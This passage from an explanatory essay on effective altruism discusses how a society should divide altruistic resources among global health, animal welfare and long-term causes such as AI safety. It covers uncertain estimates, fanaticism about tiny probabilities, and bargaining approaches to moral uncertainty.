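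Thorstad says that doubts like these may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. How much more attractive depends on how far the doubts lower the estimate, and he offers no probability of his own. Someone who accepts Ord's other figures but lowers the AI risk from 10% to 1% would raise the cost of saving a life in the constant-risk calculation from about $500 to $2,300. The cost rises less than tenfold because a lower total risk also means a longer future. This removes most, but not all, of the advantage over malaria nets. The same doubt would matter much less if the time of perils were short.

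### The highest of many uncertain estimates

People who study AI disagree widely about these probabilities. In a survey cited by the blogger titotal in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use such forecasts, though it accepts that by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late.

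Someone who compares many causes and picks the one with the highest estimate is likely to pick one that has been overestimated, even if the errors are random. Suppose ten projects all do no good, and the estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 9 units. On average, the best-looking project will seem to be worth about 14 units. With a hundred projects, the figure rises to about 23. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

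Bayesian statistics offers a remedy, which is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before seeing it. Suppose that projects in general do 0 units of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A speculative project has an estimated value of 10, and the standard deviation of the error is 9. If both follow a bell curve, the best guess at its true value is

10 × 3² / (3² + 9²) = 10 × 9/90 = 1

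A malaria programme has an estimated value of only 2, but the error is 1, so the best guess of its value is 2 × 9/(9 + 1), or 1.8. The speculative project looked five times as good as the malaria programme before the correction, but it is little more than half as good afterwards.

A longtermist can object that this example rules out their view from the start, because on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, no project could plausibly be worth 1,000. If causes differ by factors of thousands, the curve should describe orders of magnitude. Suppose the typical project is as good as malaria nets, with a standard deviation of one factor of ten, and the estimate that AI safety is 4,000 times as good as nets has an error of three factors of ten. The same formula reduces the median from 4,000 to about 2.3. But the average, which is the expected value, is about 25, because a small chance of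 an enormous value pulls it up.

A lead of 25 times over nets would justify a far smaller share of resources than a lead of 4,000 times. The smaller lead also comes more from the starting assumptions than from the estimate, since an unexamined project in this example would already average 14 times the value of nets. Nobody can check those assumptions against a record of extinctions prevented. Shrinking an estimate is better than taking it at face value, but how much to shrink it is also a judgement.

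### Good or bad for the far future?

Someone might also doubt that anyone can tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad. Philosophers call this cluelessness. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes a harmless kind from a troubling kind. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom, and eventually which people are born. There is no more reason to expect a tyrant among them than a great doctor, so these possibilities cancel out. In the troubling kind, there are serious reasons to expect good effects and serious reasons to expect bad ones, with no obvious way to weigh them.

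Asteroid defence could backfire, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Thorstad points out that leading pessimists, including Ord, think research on deflection would be a bad idea. AI safety work may have a similar problem if more reliable systems let companies build and release powerful ones sooner.

One answer is to make a best guess at the probabilities and compare the average outcomes. Tarsney thinks it would be an odd coincidence if the good and bad possibilities balanced exactly, and with so much at stake even a small imbalance would matter. But his argument requires a precise probability for each outcome. If people can say only that a $1 billion project changes the chance of extinction by somewhere between −1 and +3 in a million, the project is better than malaria nets at some values in that range and worse at others. Mogensen argues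 in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that under a plausible rule for such cases, effective altruists can't even conclude that malaria nets are a better use of money than granting the wishes of sick children.

Roussos, and more recently DiGiovanni and Thorstad in 2025, have raised the further problem that people are probably unaware of the most important long-run effects of their actions, so those effects are missing from the calculation. Tarsney similarly observes that people a hundred years ago could not have imagined most of the existential risks that worry us now.

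The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024), arguing that our expectations about the future beyond a billion years should not influence what we do, because every action has so many possible good and bad consequences over that time. But a longtermist can ignore that period and lose little. In Tarsney's model, if cancelling events come once in 100,000 years, almost none of the value lies that far ahead.

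We are probably least clueless about extinction, since it would kill everyone alive and nearly everybody agrees that this would be terrible. How good or bad it would be in the long run is less clear, because that depends on whether future lives would be good. Cluelessness is a stronger objection to work on institutions or values, whose consequences are harder to trace, but it doesn't support any particular division of a society's money.

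### Spreading money to protect against mistakes

Chappell thinks our unreliability is a reason to diversify somewhat. He finds it plausible that the correct calculation would favour some spreading of resources, because returns diminish, and that people doing the sums could easily miss this. He also thinks gut reactions against extreme conclusions often reflect information that nobody has put into a model.

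Suppose a society estimates that long-term work is ten times as good as global health, but thinks there is a 30% chance that it has the two reversed. Long-term work then scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 and global health scores 3.7. If returns are constant, the society should still put everything into long-term work. If returns are logarithmic, it should divide its money in proportion to the scores, so allowing for the possible mistake lowers long-term work's share from 91% to 66%.

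The chance of a mistake is a reason to correct the estimates, but it changes the best division of resources only if returns diminish. If they don't, spreading the money makes total failure less likely but lowers the expected good. A society might reasonably accept that trade, but it would be doing so to avoid risk, not just to correct for error.

Chappell could answer that the 30% is also a guess, made by the same fallible people, so a rule against extremes may work better in practice than another round of corrections. This seems partly right, because a society that had put nearly all its money into one field would have few people left with a reason to look for the mistake. But the rule doesn't specify how much to give to each cause, and distrust of calculation doesn't favour the present division, in which long-term causes get a tiny share.

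The same caution has to apply to global health. The small margin of error in estimates for malaria nets covers only the effects that researchers can measure. It leaves out how the people saved by the nets, and their descendants, will affect the economy, the climate and politics. A society that ignores long-run effects because it cannot check them has to ignore them for both causes. It is then comparing only benefits to people alive now, and malaria nets do better than AI safety on that measure.

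## Should a tiny chance of enormous value settle the matter?

Long-term projects can keep a higher expected value than the alternatives after every correction to the estimates, because the stakes are so large. For some people, Tarsney's calculation left the case for these projects dependent on a willingness to act on tiny probabilities, and better forecasts won't settle whether that willingness is reasonable.

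Suppose $2,000 could either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for research with one chance in 10²⁴ of leading to the 10³⁶ lives that a settled Milky Way might hold. The research is worth a trillion lives in expectation. But someone who had faced this choice every second since the Big Bang and always picked the research would have had less than one chance in two million of succeeding once, and would have let more than 400 quadrillion people die of malaria.

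Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good outcome, however tiny, beats a modest good that is certain if the outcome is valuable enough. Anyone who goes by expected value and puts no upper limit on value must accept this view. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, shares the common intuition that fanaticism is absurd but distrusts intuitions about small chances. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

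Longtermists have sometimes invited the charge of fanaticism. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) cites an example from Bostrom, who gives a 1% chance to a future of 10⁵² lives and concludes that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰, ten billion times as many. It is unsettling that an error this large makes no difference to the conclusion that a tiny cut in risk has enormous value.

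### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving him ten years. Then he offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and removes only a thousandth of the remaining chance, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the man holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

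Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to rank uncertain prospects has one of three features. It may imply that every trade is worth making, and so that the whole series is, which makes it fanatical, or "reckless" in their terms. It may be "timid", meaning that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. Or it may rank each ticket above the one before but not rank the last above the first.

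A raffle illustrates a problem with timidity, which may sound like common sense. Suppose a ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Changing the prize so that a win has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999 is surely an improvement. So is changing it again, to 100,000 lives or 998 with the same odds. After a thousand such changes, a win has a 99% chance of saving an astronomical number of lives and a 1% chance of saving nobody. Every change was an improvement, so a 9.9% chance of saving that many people must be better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000, but a timid theory might deny this.

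Wilkinson thinks opponents of fanaticism also have trouble being consistent. Suppose someone would give up saving one life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving enough others, but would never give up saving 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number. If we multiply all the lives in the first choice by 1,000, the odds and proportions stay the same but the person's answer changes. That would be reasonable for apples, because the thousandth apple is less useful than the first, but the thousandth life matters as much as the first.

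She could avoid the flip by refusing every one-in-a-billion chance, even when the alternative is a certain but trivial good. But then, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities where no prize at the lower one, however large, is better than the smallest good at the higher one.

One of Wilkinson's stranger arguments concerns the ancient Indus Valley, whose civilisation archaeologists know little about. If what matters is the total value of everything that ever happens, that total includes the lives of the valley's people, and nobody knows how much they contribute. Saving one life for certain lifts the total past a given threshold only if it would otherwise have fallen just short, whereas a tiny chance of enormous value does so whenever it succeeds. If uncertainty about the past is wide enough, the tiny chance is more likely to get the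 total past the threshold, whatever the threshold is. For a one-in-a-billion chance, this requires a spread of around a billion lives, with extreme values fairly likely.

So even someone who rejects fanaticism has to choose the long shot. Yet if she first spent years excavating and learned exactly how well those people had lived, she would choose the certain life, no matter what she had found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism. Russell (2021) replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principles behind this argument and a related one from Beckstead and Thomas are inconsistent with fanaticism, so a fanatic can use them only in a restricted form.

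### Ignoring small chances or capping value

The oldest way to resist fanaticism is to ignore any chance below a threshold, which the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set at 1 in 10,000. This simple rule fails because any outcome is improbable if described in enough detail. Ten more years of life, for example, could unfold in countless ways, each with a chance below the threshold, so the rule would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair it by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes, good or bad.

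Under the repaired rule with Buffon's threshold, a chance just above 1 in 10,000 of saving one person is still better than a chance just below it of saving 10⁸⁰ people. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen adds that someone who follows the rule can end up paying for something she could have kept for free.

The other main approach is to cap value, so that beyond some point extra lives add almost nothing. But if the cap applies to the whole universe, the importance of helping someone today depends on how much good has already happened elsewhere. If flourishing civilisations in remote galaxies had brought the universe close to the cap, ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly matter.

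Capping the value an outcome can have doesn't get rid of long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians record an equally happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would benefit a few people, and only if the conspiracy happened. If the records are true, the world is already near the cap, so benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. The second policy might therefore be better, although it will almost certainly help nobody. Risk aversion doesn't avoid fanaticism either, unless it is extreme.

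### What a fanatical society would fund

Fanaticism has its own problems. Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of saving 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of saving 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, so by expected value the gamble is worth more than any finite number of lives. It is therefore better than every one of its own possible results, and someone who played it would always want to trade the result for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory, even one that doesn't rely on expected value, implies that some gamble is better than every one of its possible results.

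Fanatics must also prefer any chance of infinite value, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, and who must choose between building a superb utopia and researching ways to achieve infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would spend nearly everything on the research, and would keep doing so even as they grew more certain that it was hopeless.

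A society that accepted fanaticism would therefore have no reason to stop at AI safety and pandemics. Wilkinson's main example is research into computers made of positronium, an exotic kind of matter, which might one day run happy minds forever. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the practical difference might be small, because a civilisation has to survive before it can achieve anything infinite. But the reasons would become bizarre, since the main point of preventing climate change might be to help somebody someday discover a source of infinite value.

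On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, AI work does 40 trillion times as much good per dollar as malaria nets. At that ratio, even with diminishing returns, Greaves and Tarsney's formula assigns all but a ten-billionth of world output to reducing risk, leaving about $12,000 a year for all of humanity to live on. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to limit how much the least likely and most populous futures count, or reject the formula.

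### Longtermism without fanaticism

In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson asks whether critics can reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, whatever the facts about the future. He assumes, in their favor, that society can always help present people with certainty and that any attempt to help future people has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of working. The critics must then hold that such a chance is never better than a guaranteed benefit now, no matter how many future people it would help or how much.

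Rejecting fanaticism is not enough to support the critics' position. They must refuse one of the roughly 6,900 trades the devil needs to reduce a certainty to a 1 in 1,000 chance. Someone who ignores only chances below 1 in 10,000, or one in a billion, has no reason to refuse any of those trades.

Critics could instead deny that helping future people is better even when success is certain, because a different policy leads to different people being born. Wilkinson argues against this too. Suppose one policy gives a present person a great life and two future people decent ones. A second gives the present person a decent life and two different future people great ones. If it doesn't matter who has which life, the second policy is as good as a third that gives great lives to the present person and one of the original future people, and a decent life to the other. The third policy is better than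 the first, since one person gains and nobody loses. The second must then be better than the first too, unless critics can reject one of these steps.

A cap on value defeats longtermism only if the cap is low. By Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, while spending it on bed nets saves 250,000 lives. The nets do better only if everything a catastrophe would destroy counts for less than 25 billion lives, about three times the number of people now alive. If $1 billion now cuts the risk by only a thirtieth as much, that threshold rises to 750 billion lives, still far below their smallest estimate of 100 trillion future lives.

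Caring about average well-being also limits the value of extra people. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and society can either raise them all to 2 or add a trillion people at 1.5. The first option gives a higher average. But Tarsney and Thomas argue that the average should include everyone the choice doesn't affect, such as past people and animals. If we also count a quadrillion creatures with a welfare of 0, adding the trillion people raises the average about 150 times as much as the first option does. So even on this view, humanity's survival can matter a great deal.

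Wilkinson concludes that critics need to argue about facts, such as how many people the future will contain and whether anybody can help them. Thorstad makes this kind of argument in his work on the time of perils.

### One donor's chance and a whole society's

Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring very small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. She rejects the objection that existential risks are too unlikely to matter. Ord estimates the risk for this century at one in six, far above any sensible threshold for ignoring it. But a funding decision turns on the chance that the money prevents a catastrophe, which depends on the amount.

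The table follows Greaves and MacAskill in assuming that the first $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk from AI and that the effect of further spending follows the logarithmic curve. It uses both their cautious estimate of the risk and Ord's much higher one.

| Spending on AI safety | Chance of averting catastrophe if the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One donor's $5,000 | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 200 million |
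| The first $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A year of American charity and foreign aid, $791 billion | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 130 |

The donor's chance of making the difference is tiny on either estimate, but the society's may not be. For comparison, the village council's dam had a 1-in-500 chance. The society's spending would still very likely not change whether humanity survives, but governments regularly pay to reduce risks of this size.

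If 200,000 donors each ignored a 1-in-200-million chance, they would together pass up a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. To avoid this kind of problem, the philosopher Pruss (2022) proposes disregarding improbable extremes when choosing a policy instead of when making each separate decision. A donor can then ask what people like her should do together. The result would still depend on the estimated risk. With Buffon's threshold, a society that put its entire altruistic budget into AI safety would count its effect if the risk is 10% and ignore it if the risk is 0.1%.

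People already act on small chances. On a single short drive, a seatbelt has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving the driver's life. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to construct a view that dismisses mainstream long-term projects without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

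Wilkinson offers a bolder defence of long shots. Many people make moral choices, so if they all go by expected value, their long shots will average out and some will succeed. This argument works for independent gambles, such as funding many unrelated medical projects. It is weaker for extinction, because donors to AI safety are all betting on the same event. Pooling their money raises the chance of success, but they will all succeed or fail together.

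### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and prominent longtermist who later went to prison for fraud, once said he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and everything good in it and a 49% chance of destroying it. One round raises expected value by 2%, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. If the offer is repeated, the same reasoning favours accepting every time.

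| Rounds | Value if the world survives | Chance that it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | about 1 in 400 trillion | 2.69 |

After ten rounds, expected value has risen by about 22%, and the chance that anything survives is about 0.1%. Each bet was close to a coin toss, but repeating it produced a long shot, as the devil's trades did. A longtermist who goes purely by expected value, with no limit on value, has to keep taking these bets even though extinction becomes almost certain. Someone who caps value can stop once another doubling no longer counts as twice as good.

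Chappell wants to confine this kind of reasoning to the philosophy seminar. He distinguishes it from speculation that gives people more options and protects them from more kinds of disaster, such as arguments for taking AI risk or shrimp welfare seriously. Double-or-nothing bets reduce people's options and increase the danger, and he groups them with stealing for charity and political violence.

His reason is the same distrust of human calculation that leads him to favour diversifying. A small error can reverse the case for the double-or-nothing bet. If the true chance of winning is 49% instead of 51%, ten rounds lower expected value by 18%. At either chance, ten rounds would almost certainly destroy the world. By contrast, a society that gives a share of its money to AI safety usually loses only that share if the case for it turns out to be mistaken.

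Chappell still wants society to fund long-term causes, because he thinks only someone with overwhelming confidence that the arguments for them are wrong could safely dismiss them. He requires a speculative claim to be credible on the evidence before it deserves any money, rather than relying on made-up probabilities, and he admits that no algorithm can decide which claims pass. His test sets a threshold for the quality of the evidence, not the size of the probability. It excludes positronium computers and includes AI risk, but it is harder to apply to work that both protects people and adds to the danger, as some AI safety research may do.

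## How should a society divide resources when it is unsure which moral outlook is right?

In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander worried that he had to choose between two extreme views: either animals don't matter morally at all, or they matter enough, given how many there are, to outweigh every other concern. He dropped this line of reasoning for the sake of his sanity. Chappell, who takes up the dilemma, agrees that the correct weight for animals has no realistic chance of falling exactly where it would justify a balanced approach.

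In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, compared malaria nets, which then saved a year of human life for about $100, with campaigns that persuade companies to stop caging hens. He estimated that the campaigns spared 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. The campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good as the nets if a hen matters as much as a person, 100 times as much if she matters a hundredth as much, and no good at all if hens don't matter. The two causes do equal good only if a person matters exactly 10,000 times as much as a hen.

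Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs, both factual and moral, that favours a certain kind of giving. Longtermism can be part of a worldview. More data won't settle a moral question such as how much a hen matters, and intelligent people who know the arguments for each worldview still disagree. A society therefore has to spend its altruistic budget without knowing which worldview is right.

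### Averaging across worldviews

One answer is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, such as tomorrow's weather, and maximise expected choiceworthiness. To do this, a society scores how good each option is according to each worldview, multiplies each score by its credence in that worldview (its degree of confidence, expressed as a probability), and picks the option with the highest total. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019) that this is the most popular theory of how to act under moral uncertainty.

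Suppose a society has $100 million to give away and is unsure which of three worldviews is right. One unit in the table is the good done by spending a dollar on malaria nets. The 100 for animals is Karnofsky's figure if a hen matters a hundredth as much as a person, and the 4,000 for long-term work comes from Greaves and MacAskill's smallest population estimate. The credences are invented, and for simplicity each worldview assigns value only to its own cause.

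| Worldview | Credence | Claimed value per dollar | Credence × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Animal welfare | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| Longtermism | 10% | 4,000 | 400 |

The society would spend all $100 million on long-term causes, even though it is 90% confident that longtermism is wrong. This is called swamping, where the worldview with the highest claimed stakes dominates the decision, however little credence it has. If the credence in longtermism fell to 1% and the other two worldviews kept their relative shares, long-term work would still win by 40 to 33. On Greaves and MacAskill's main population estimate, which makes AI work 40 trillion times as good as nets, a credence of one in a trillion would be enough for long-term work to win. Diminishing returns soften this only slightly. If all three causes had logarithmic returns and started from the same level of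 funding, long-term work would get 93%, animals 7% and global health about 0.1%.

Worldviews other than longtermism can also outweigh all the rest. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but has read that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. She concludes that she should devote nearly all her time and money to insects.

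The averaging rule is popular because it works well in other cases. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives an example in which someone has 51% credence in one moral theory and 49% in another. Option A scores 10 on the first theory and −10 on the second, option C scores the reverse, and option B scores 9 on both. Acting on the likelier theory means choosing A, which has a 49% chance of being terrible. The averages, weighted by credence, are 0.2 for A, −0.2 for C and 9 for B, so the rule selects B, as most people would.

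But averaging requires a common unit, and the choice of unit can reverse the result. Suppose a society has 50% credence that a hen matters a hundredth as much as a person, and 50% that it matters a billionth as much. Measured in people, a hen is worth about 1/200 of a person on average. Measured in hens, a person is worth either 100 or a billion hens, which averages about 500 million, so a hen is worth only about 1/500,000,000 of a person.

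Some philosophers therefore rescale the worldviews so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same size on each. In the example, spending $100 million on a worldview's own cause would score 1, and spending nothing on it would score 0. Each cause's score per dollar is then proportional to the credence behind it, so global health, with 60%, gets the entire budget. Changing the units has moved the averaging rule's whole allocation from longtermism to global health, and neither result looks much like a compromise.

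One option is to give everything to the worldview with the most credence, whatever the stakes. Philosophers call this "my favourite theory". Lloyd gives an example of how badly this can go wrong. Suppose 98 theories with 1% credence each all say that option A is best and B is worst, while one theory with 2% says the opposite. Someone who acts on her favourite theory chooses B, although she is 98% confident that it is the worst option.

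### A share for each worldview

A simpler idea is to divide the budget in proportion to the credences, so the society spends $60 million on global health, $30 million on animals and $10 million on long-term causes.

Lloyd defends this idea with the case of a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that strongly favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. Lloyd finds it appropriate for her to split the money 60/40. But suppose that, on each theory, a percentage point of the money is worth 5 if it goes to the favoured cause and 1 if it goes to the other. Under the averaging rule, she should then give everything to health, because each point moved there raises the average by 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8.

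Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) observe in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly proportionally, although no existing theory of moral uncertainty supported doing so. They suggest that the proportional answer may be part of common sense, at least when the charities are independent of each other.

Common sense about splitting money is not always reliable. Lloyd mentions research showing that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar people offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. He replies that his intuition about the banker holds up better on reflection than any intuition he has about splitting investments. That is weak support by itself, so he and others have tried to derive the split from a theory.

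One source of such theories is the moral parliament. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) credits Nick Bostrom and others with the suggestion that people should treat competing moral theories like delegates to a parliament. Much depends on whether the delegates vote, bargain or do both. If the example society gave its worldviews seats in proportion to its credence in them and decided everything by majority vote, the global health delegates would have 60% of the seats and could take the whole budget.

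Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider only bargaining, using a standard solution devised by the mathematician John Nash. The parties are moral theories, and the disagreement point is what each would get if the talks failed. Nash's solution is the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. To give likelier theories more influence, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each theory's gain to the power of the credence in that theory.

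Suppose that if talks failed, none of the three causes would get any money. If h, a and l are the millions spent on health, animals and long-term causes, the society should maximise

h^0.6 × (100a)^0.3 × (4,000l)^0.1, where h + a + l = 100.

The 100 and the 4,000 multiply the product by the same amount however the society divides the money, so they can't affect which division is best. At the best division, shifting a little money from one cause to another no longer raises the product, which requires

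0.6/h = 0.3/a = 0.1/l.

The solution is h = 60, a = 30 and l = 10, which is the proportional split. The method needs no common unit, and a longtermist who claimed a value of 4 trillion instead of 4,000 would get no more money.

This result depends partly on the assumption that value rises linearly with spending. Lloyd changes the banker's health theory to be averse to risk, so that value rises with the square root of spending. If the disagreement point is a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding everything equals its credence, the health share falls from 60% to about 50%. If it is the worst outcome for each theory, as in the calculation above, the share falls to 43%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its favoured cause's funding.

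The other assumption is the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the imaginary delegates failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that no fact settles what it is, and suggest choosing whichever point gives sensible results. But if the point is chosen that way, the sensible results aren't independent evidence for the method.

Under the formula, splitting the money and tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it are also equally good, because each theory's expected share is the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split would be just as happy with the coin. Thousands of small donors each tossing a coin would together reproduce the split, but a government that tossed one coin for its whole aid budget would not.

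### When one project serves several worldviews

Bargaining does better than a fixed split when several worldviews value the same project. Suppose someone with a global health worldview values a dollar spent on pandemic preparedness as much as 80 cents spent on malaria nets, and a longtermist values it as much as 50 cents spent on AI safety. With fixed shares, neither would fund pandemic preparedness, because each has an option they like better.

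Now suppose the longtermists move their $10 million into pandemic work on condition that the health side moves $20 million there too. The society then spends $40 million on nets, $30 million on pandemics and $30 million on animals. The health side values a dollar of pandemic work as much as 80 cents of nets, so it values the new split as much as $64 million of nets, up from $60 million. The longtermists value a dollar of pandemic work as much as 50 cents of AI safety, so they value the new split as much as $15 million of AI safety, up from $10 million. Both sides gain and the animal side loses nothing. Such deals are possible because 0.8 and 0.5 add up to more than 1. If each side valued a dollar of pandemic work at only 40 cents, no deal could help both.

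Any pandemic budget between $20 million and $50 million leaves both sides at least as well off as before. The health side gets the whole gain at the bottom of that range, and the longtermists get it at the top. With the disagreement point unchanged, the Nash formula gives a budget of $50 million, which leaves the health side at 60 and raises the longtermists to 25. A society could reasonably object that the side with six times the credence should get some of the gain.

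Lloyd's property rights theory models each moral theory as an economic agent who owns a share of the budget equal to the credence in that theory. Each agent may spend its share, trade it or make contracts. Agents trade only when both sides gain, so none ends up with less than its own share could have achieved. To set the terms of trade, Lloyd uses a bargaining rule that, unlike Nash's, also works for moral theories that reject expected value.

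He applies this to a woman choosing both a career and where to give. She has some credence in a theory on which the world most needs money for global health, and some in a theory on which it most needs climate researchers like her. The agent representing the climate theory can use money to buy some of the working hours held by the agent representing the health theory. The woman then spends more of her career on climate research than her credence in the climate theory alone would imply, and gives all of her donations to health. A society could make a similar trade if one cause were short of skilled people and another short of money.

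Others use looser versions of this idea. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* describes internal bargaining, in which agents representing each moral theory receive resources in proportion to credence in that theory and then negotiate. Chappell divides resources among "subagents", each acting on a different worldview, in rough proportion to how credible he finds it. One might focus on helping shrimp, another on the long-term future, and another on the most reliable ways to help people today. He thinks averaging may suit ideal reasoners but is too risky for the rest of us.

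Chappell concludes from this that moral theories may not be meant to guide people directly. A theory instead guides a subagent in using its share, and the person only decides how large each share should be. The resulting mixture is not ideal by any theory's standards, but he believes it protects against both swamping and the neglect of unfamiliar causes. However, someone still has to make the hard judgement of how much credence each worldview deserves.

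### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes a policy of this kind, which divides resources across several different worldviews, and lists four.

- Global Health and Wellbeing favours evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people.
- Global Catastrophic Risk favours preventing unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
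- Scientific and Technological Progress favours improvements in discovery and innovation that build on each other.
- The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to animals.

The foundation acknowledges the case against its own policy. With perfect information, it might find that one worldview offers far better opportunities than the others. It should then fund only that one, just as an investor who knew which share would do best would buy only that share. Philanthropists also have less reason than investors to avoid risk, because failing to do good has no equivalent of bankruptcy.

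The foundation's main reply is that worldviews may have no shared scale. Other people may think that someone who treats human and animal suffering alike misses what is distinctively bad about human suffering. They disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much, so the foundation thinks converting everything into lives saved would misrepresent some worldviews. It therefore divides money according to how credible each worldview seems overall. It accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard, and admits that the idea of incomparable values is controversial.

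If values really are incomparable, nobody can show that the foundation gives the right amount to catastrophic risk, or show that it gives too much by adding up the good it forgoes elsewhere. The foundation claims no precise formula and bases its long-term share on judgements about credibility and opportunities.

The foundation would still diversify if a common scale existed, because each worldview has a limited number of excellent opportunities. The foundation also wants to keep learning. Staff who already work in several fields can redirect money quickly when views change, and the foundation reports that its views have changed significantly over the past decade. Lessons from one cause also apply to others, and people with different starting points notice each other's blind spots. These reasons support keeping an experienced team in each field, which might cost only a few per cent of the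 budget, but they don't help much in deciding whether a field should get 20% or 60%.

Karnofsky's original case put more weight on expected value. He guessed that, in fields like animal welfare or AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good once the best opportunities had funding. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a fixed sum does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Giving one such sum to each worldview does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving all ten to the best worldview does only 2 × 5 = 10.

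Spreading does more good in this example because the best worldview is only five times as good as each of the others. If it were 1,000 times as good, concentrating would do 2,000 units of good and spreading would do 1,009. With Karnofsky's numbers, concentrating does more good than spreading evenly once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. He accepted that the argument holds only for worldviews with reasonably similar expected value, and said he tended to see the plausible ones as being "in the same ballpark". A longtermist who believes the ratio is 4,000 has no reason to accept that the values are similar.

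The figures are also out of date. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best work in a field such as AI risk, and that returns would diminish strongly if spending went much higher. Coefficient Giving now spends many times that on AI.

Karnofsky's other main argument treats worldviews as people with different values, who must agree on a rule for spending before any of them knows who will be rich. Each might accept that whoever ends up with most of the money should fund the others' favourite causes, up to the point where returns fall steeply. On his numbers, a rich person who gave up nine-tenths of her spending on her own cause would lose only half of what she could have achieved there, and she would gain a lot from the rule if someone else were rich. He thought this reasoning suited large funders, but not someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

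### Which worldviews get a share?

If every worldview got an equal share, anyone could increase the money for a cause by describing it as two worldviews. Dividing global health into "saving lives" and "raising incomes" would raise its share in the example from a third to a half. Weighting by credence prevents this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that splitting a theory with 60% credence into two identical copies with 30% each changes nothing, because h^0.3 × h^0.3 = h^0.6. Karnofsky also said that diversifying doesn't mean dividing money evenly.

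However, the credences depend on how people define the categories. Chappell has suggested replacing the usual division into global health, animals and the long term with one between pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in human capacities, and high-impact long shots. Under his scheme, pain relief for human fetuses belongs with animal welfare, because its value comes from reducing suffering and not from what healthier people go on to do.

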